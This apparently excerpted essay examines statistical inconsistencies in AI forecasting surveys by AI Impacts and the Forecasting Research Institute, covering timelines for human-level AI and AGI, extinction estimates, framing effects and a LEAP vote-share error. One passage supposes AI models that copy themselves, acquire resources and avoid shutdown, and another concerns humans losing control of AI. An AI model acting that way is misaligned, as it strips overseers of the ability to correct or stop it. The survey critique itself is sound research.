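Two groups answered questions about the same event, HLMI, in different formats, so differences in meaning can't explain the next inconsistency. One group, given the fixed-probabilities format, estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other, given the fixed-years format, estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The table shows the median answers from both groups on one timeline.

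| Years after 2023 | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

The two groups' answers can be compared directly at 20 years, where the fixed-probabilities group put the chance at 50% and the fixed-years group put it at 30%. The fixed-years group also gave dates twice as far away for both a 10% and a 50% chance. Averaging the fitted curves gives the same ratio, with a 50% chance after 17 years for fixed probabilities and after 34 years for fixed years.

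The effect appeared in every survey and across the milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Among respondents asked in the other format, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043.

The published date of 2047 for HLMI comes from a curve that averages the two formats. Each format's fitted curve rises over time, so the average does too and automatically passes the deadline check. Readers can find the conflict between the formats only by looking at them separately.

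Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts used both formats each time. The HLMI forecast fell by 13 years from 2022 to 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the fall doesn't seem to be noise, although it is smaller than the 17-year difference between formats.

### Extinction and loss of control

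In 2023, AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
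|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it should not be more likely than all the ways combined, but the median estimate for it is twice as high.

When the same two medians appeared in 2022, Grace suggested that the difference might mean little, because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, different people saw each question, and the median was near the boundary between the two clusters. The 2023 figures fit this explanation well. The share of people answering 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control, so the median was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. With 1,321 people answering the general question and 661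 the one about control, chance alone would produce a difference of at least four points about one time in ten.

The clustering of answers at round numbers explains why the gap between the medians looks so large, but it may not explain why there is a gap at all. The mean, which doesn't jump between round numbers, is also higher for loss of control, by about three percentage points, and the medians were in the same order in both years. Naming a cause in the question may help people imagine the outcome, which would make this a small framing effect.

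Besides answering one of the three questions above, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. The worst of these, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general was much higher, at 16.2%, a difference that the medians hide. To produce this gap, some people must think that AI is more dangerous if HLMI never arrives, or have answered inconsistently, or have counted permanent disempowerment as less than "extremely bad". The first view can be coherent, since weaker AI might destroy humanity before anyone builds HLMI. Dividing 100% among five options may also lead people to give less to each extreme.

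### Five medians that sum to 75%

The question about the five effects also gives a real example of medians that don't sum to 100% even though each person's answers do. AI Impacts told respondents that their probabilities had to add up to 100%. A 2019 survey of AI researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues offered the same five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues quote its medians.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | AI Impacts 2023, mean | AI Impacts 2023, median | Zhang and colleagues 2019, median |
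|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Sum | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The 2023 medians sum to 75%, but the means of the same answers sum to 100%, so the shortfall comes entirely from taking a separate median for each row. The 2019 medians also sum to 75%, for the same reason if Zhang and colleagues also required each person's answers to total 100%.

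The choice of average also changes the apparent balance of opinion. In the 2023 survey, the median probability for an extremely good outcome was twice that for an extremely bad one, while the mean was about two and a half times as high.

### How much the inconsistencies matter

In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace lists inconsistency across framings among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Grace still holds that one result is robust: the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome from AI. The median was 5% on three of the four questions in 2023 and 10% on the other. It was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the result can't be due to people with a special interest in the danger.

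As part of the argument, Grace uses answers about extinction within 100 years to infer a lower bound on respondents' estimates for extinction at any time. By the deadline rule, anyone who gives 5% to the first must give at least 5% to the second. Only about a quarter of respondents saw the question with the 100-year limit, but AI Impacts chose them at random, so their median can be used to estimate the median of the whole sample. Grace concludes that the sample as a whole puts the risk over all time at 5% or more.

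The inference is valid for people whose answers are coherent, and it shows what the respondents are committed to, but it less reliably predicts what they would say if asked. The same reasoning applied to loss of control would put the median for AI advances of any kind at 10% or more, but respondents asked directly about AI advances of any kind gave a median of 5%. Grace's claim still holds because it uses only the lower figure, which the direct question also supports.

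The 5% median may be robust partly because the answers cluster. If a large group of people answer exactly 5%, the median can stay there while many other answers change, and the means of the four questions do range from 9% to 19.4%. The versions are also similar. None asks for odds in the form "1 in X", for example, a format that drew far lower estimates from a different group of people. And as Grace points out, we can't tell from the answers how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment. The surveys show that concern about such outcomes is common among AI researchers, which was Grace's main point, but they are a poor basis for choosing between a risk of 5% and one of 15%.

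Adamczewski proposes instead to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and merge the date forecasts with equal weight. One reason is that a single combined forecast would stop writers from choosing the date that suits them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both milestones, and 13 gave neither.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
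|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged by Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Merging the answers makes sense if the gap is purely a framing effect, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast of either. The merged answers also mix forecasts that assume no major disruption with forecasts that don't. A middle date can also misrepresent a divided group. When Adamczewski plotted the chances respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, one large cluster was near zero and another was near 100%.

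Another oddity is that the merged 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either milestone alone. This is possible because Adamczewski also replaced the mean of the individual curves with their median, which gives less weight to people who expect a very long wait. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement, and "very low" confidence in the switch to medians.

Adamczewski replies to critics of merging that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to combining inconsistent answers should object to that too. The reply is partly persuasive, but those two formats certainly concern the same event, and nobody has shown that HLMI and FAOL do. Until someone shows this, it is safer to quote both dates and say how far apart they are.

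### The forecasts as history

All of these dates reflect what researchers thought in October 2023, and AI soon improved, notably in mathematics. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2024 AI Index, a report on AI progress published that April, placed AI behind people at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

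The forecasts for mathematics contain another odd ordering. The group's 50% date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no human input beyond a list of problems was later than its 2047 date for HLMI. The group therefore expected machines to be better than people at every task before they could solve such a problem, which makes sense only if the problem is also too hard for human workers. Because mostly different people answered the two questions, this is again stronger evidence about the effect of the wording than about any individual's beliefs.

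*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports more recent survey results from AI Impacts. These are probably from the 2024 survey, because the number of researchers matches neither the 2022 nor the 2023 sample.

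## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and expert panel, 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, had a group of people argue about their answers for months, whereas AI Impacts collects quick answers from thousands of researchers. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. One of the institute's posts counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers in another post, written with the institute, but that post also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the first count must be correct.

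Over the tournament's four stages, participants made private forecasts and then revised them in teams. The institute paid prizes for persuasive explanations. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the debates changed few minds. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%.

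The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### Totals larger than their parts

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, and adds their sums.

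| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Stated total | 9.05% | 1% |

The institute asked for the totals separately, so they didn't have to match the sums. A coherent person's total can be lower than the sum, because two catastrophes might both happen, or higher, because the list leaves out some causes. It can't be lower than the estimate for the most likely single cause, and neither total is.

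For catastrophe, causes missing from the list could easily account for the gap of about one percentage point. The gap for extinction is harder to explain, because unlisted causes would have to contribute about 0.53 percentage points, more than AI, which has the highest estimate on the list. The gap is proportionally larger for 2050, where the total is 0.3% but AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to only 0.04%. The table has no figure for pathogens by 2050, but under the deadline rule it shouldn't exceed the 0.012% for 2100.

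The medians could show such a gap even if every superforecaster was coherent, because people who fear different causes may each have a high total while the median for every cause stays low. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for one risk also tended to give higher estimates for the others. If participants had ranked in the same order on every cause, the medians would have added up exactly, so the strong correlation makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole gap. Some people may also have answered the general question with a round 1% but worked out much smaller numbers for specific causes. Only the individual answers could show how much each explanation contributed. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which not everyone answered.

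The same follow-up survey allows a check on conditional estimates. The 78 superforecasters who took part had given a median probability of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the estimated risk.

A person who held both views would have to give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because that chance multiplied by 1% couldn't exceed 0.225%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it 40%. But the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. The tournament's median for extinction from any cause was also 1%, so someone who read the question literally may have thought that AGI made no difference. The apparent quadrupling could come partly from comparing extinction caused by AI with extinction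 from any cause.

A later project by the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. The skeptics gave a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%. For these figures to be coherent, their estimate without such a finding must be about 0.091%, because 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%. The unlikely finding would therefore raise their estimate tenfold, while its absence would lower it only slightly.

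### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

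The first median for extinction is 750,000 times the second, and for AI the ratio is 600,000. In the AI Impacts surveys different people saw each wording, but here the same people answered both, so some of them either contradicted themselves or changed their minds after seeing the examples. The medians don't show how many. If many people had originally answered 0% and many others 5% or more, a modest number of changed answers could have moved the median a long way.

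The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Readers may also misunderstand the new format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X, because people may take the larger X for the larger risk. The review also says frequencies can work better than percentages for risks below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals.

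Some evidence suggests that the examples had an effect of their own. Karger told Rodriguez that when the institute repeated the survey without the rarest events, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have misjudged the risk or meant only that it was very low. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the examples, and give the examples in the same format as the answers.

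Tegan McCaslin of the institute thinks the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The tournament's results give this some support, since the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were willing to write very small percentages. A critic replied that an effect of this size could be a thousand times weaker among superforecasters and still matter enormously. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second version on superforecasters or experts.

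Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that it is hard to read an answer of 5% as a tiny number. Karger's example of Lina Khan suggests that people do sometimes use percentages loosely. Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at "maybe like 15%". Still, 1 in 15 million isn't necessarily closer to what the public believes. Someone who has just seen 1 in 10 million given as the chance that a newborn becomes president may choose a similar number without a precise view about extinction.

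### Whether such numbers should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not rely on these estimates. A forecast can rest on how often similar events have happened, as an insurer's does, or on a well-tested theory, as a prediction of an asteroid's path does. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of extinction by AI have neither basis, which leaves only personal judgment. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to events that happen once in 10,000 times, the estimates are a hundred times too high, but they worsen the average Brier score by only about 0.0001, which no tournament of normal size could detect.

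Karger's best reply is that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. A legislator who calls for action on AI risk, or dismisses it, is assuming something about the size of that risk, and stating a number lets others see and challenge the assumption. Karger also thinks researchers can test ways of asking about rare events on events whose frequency they know. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger doesn't know whether giving people such comparisons helps on average, but larger experiments can test this.

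This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but a weaker one for using 0.38% or 3% in a cost-benefit calculation, because accuracy on insect stings may not carry over to an event without precedent. Some decisions, such as how to divide resources among risks, depend less on the exact figure. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks.

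### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In its November 2025 report, the institute presented the 23% figure as the chance of rapid progress.

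Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. The blogger titotal then worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

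In titotal's example, a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the panelist gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it doesn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%.

So even if LEAP had asked for the probability of the panel's verdict, the panelist would have given an answer well above their own 23%. LEAP instead asked for a share of the panel, so the best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the same panelist expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to do so otherwise. The institute uses squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, again 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median,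 20%.

If a panelist with those expectations answered 23%, their own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%, because 4.3% × 90% + 95.7% × 20% = 23%. But many panelists probably never did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and the superforecaster David Mathers, one of the panelists, later admitted misreading it. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was roughly right about their views. Because panelists may have interpreted the question differently, nobody can recover the average expert's probability from the 23%.

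By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger and a colleague, Connacher Murphy, defended the question itself. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. Because the question asks about the group, even a panelist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can be rewarded for predicting the others' votes accurately. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

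Scoring is a good reason to ask about the panel, as titotal accepted, but a single answer mixes what a panelist expects from AI with what they expect from the panel. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate but thinks the others will vote at random could give the same answer as one who is unsure which scenario will happen. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and then adding a scoreable question about the panel. The answers could then be checked against each other.

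Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots made coffee and loaded dishwashers in some homes. Because no scenario described less progress, respondents might have treated this one as the minimum and raised all their expectations.

An author of the report replied that "best matching" already covers slower worlds, because the slow scenario would still be the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. On this reading the three options are exhaustive, so the shares should sum to 100%. But the 28% for slow progress then includes a world in which AI stops improving altogether, which readers wouldn't guess from the scenario's description. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the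 low share for "slow" showed that respondents didn't find that scenario demanding. Bouchard correctly answered that responses to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another. The gap between the AI Impacts forecasts for tasks and occupations is a good reason to test more than one version.

### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a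 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than the experts' forecasts would be without that assumption. If one person held all these views, the product rule would give the figures in the last column.

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
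| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls around 2057 or 2058. The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without repeating the condition, so a reader could easily take it to mean an overall 50% chance by that year. The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. These figures are medians of separate answers, so the calculation is only approximate for the group. LEAP asked for a probability this time, though it still concerns the panel's verdict.

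Even the conditional median of 2050 is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence. High-level machine intelligence is a harder target because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. No one person could coherently expect the harder target to be met first, but the surveys asked different people, about two and a half years apart.

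Estimates of quantities such as economic growth allow a similar check. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy both overall and under different scenarios for AI progress. The median overall forecast was 2.5% annual growth, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, the economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%.

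A person's expected growth rate must equal the average of their expected rates in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. With a 14% chance of rapid progress and an overall forecast of 2.5%, growth of 2.0% without rapid progress would imply growth of about 5.6% with it (86% × 2.0% + 14% × 5.6% = 2.5%). An economist with the same overall forecast and probabilities who expects less than 5.6% under rapid progress must expect AI to raise growth in the slower scenarios too. This is again only a rough guide for the group, because the growth forecasts are medians and the probabilities are means.

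LEAP's eighth wave also included forecasts of AI capabilities that models soon reached. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in 2030.

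Those two forecasts are consistent with the rules of probability, but together they imply an abrupt slowdown. The record would double in about seven months during 2026, then take roughly two and a half to three years to double again. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026, and 18 minutes below the experts'.
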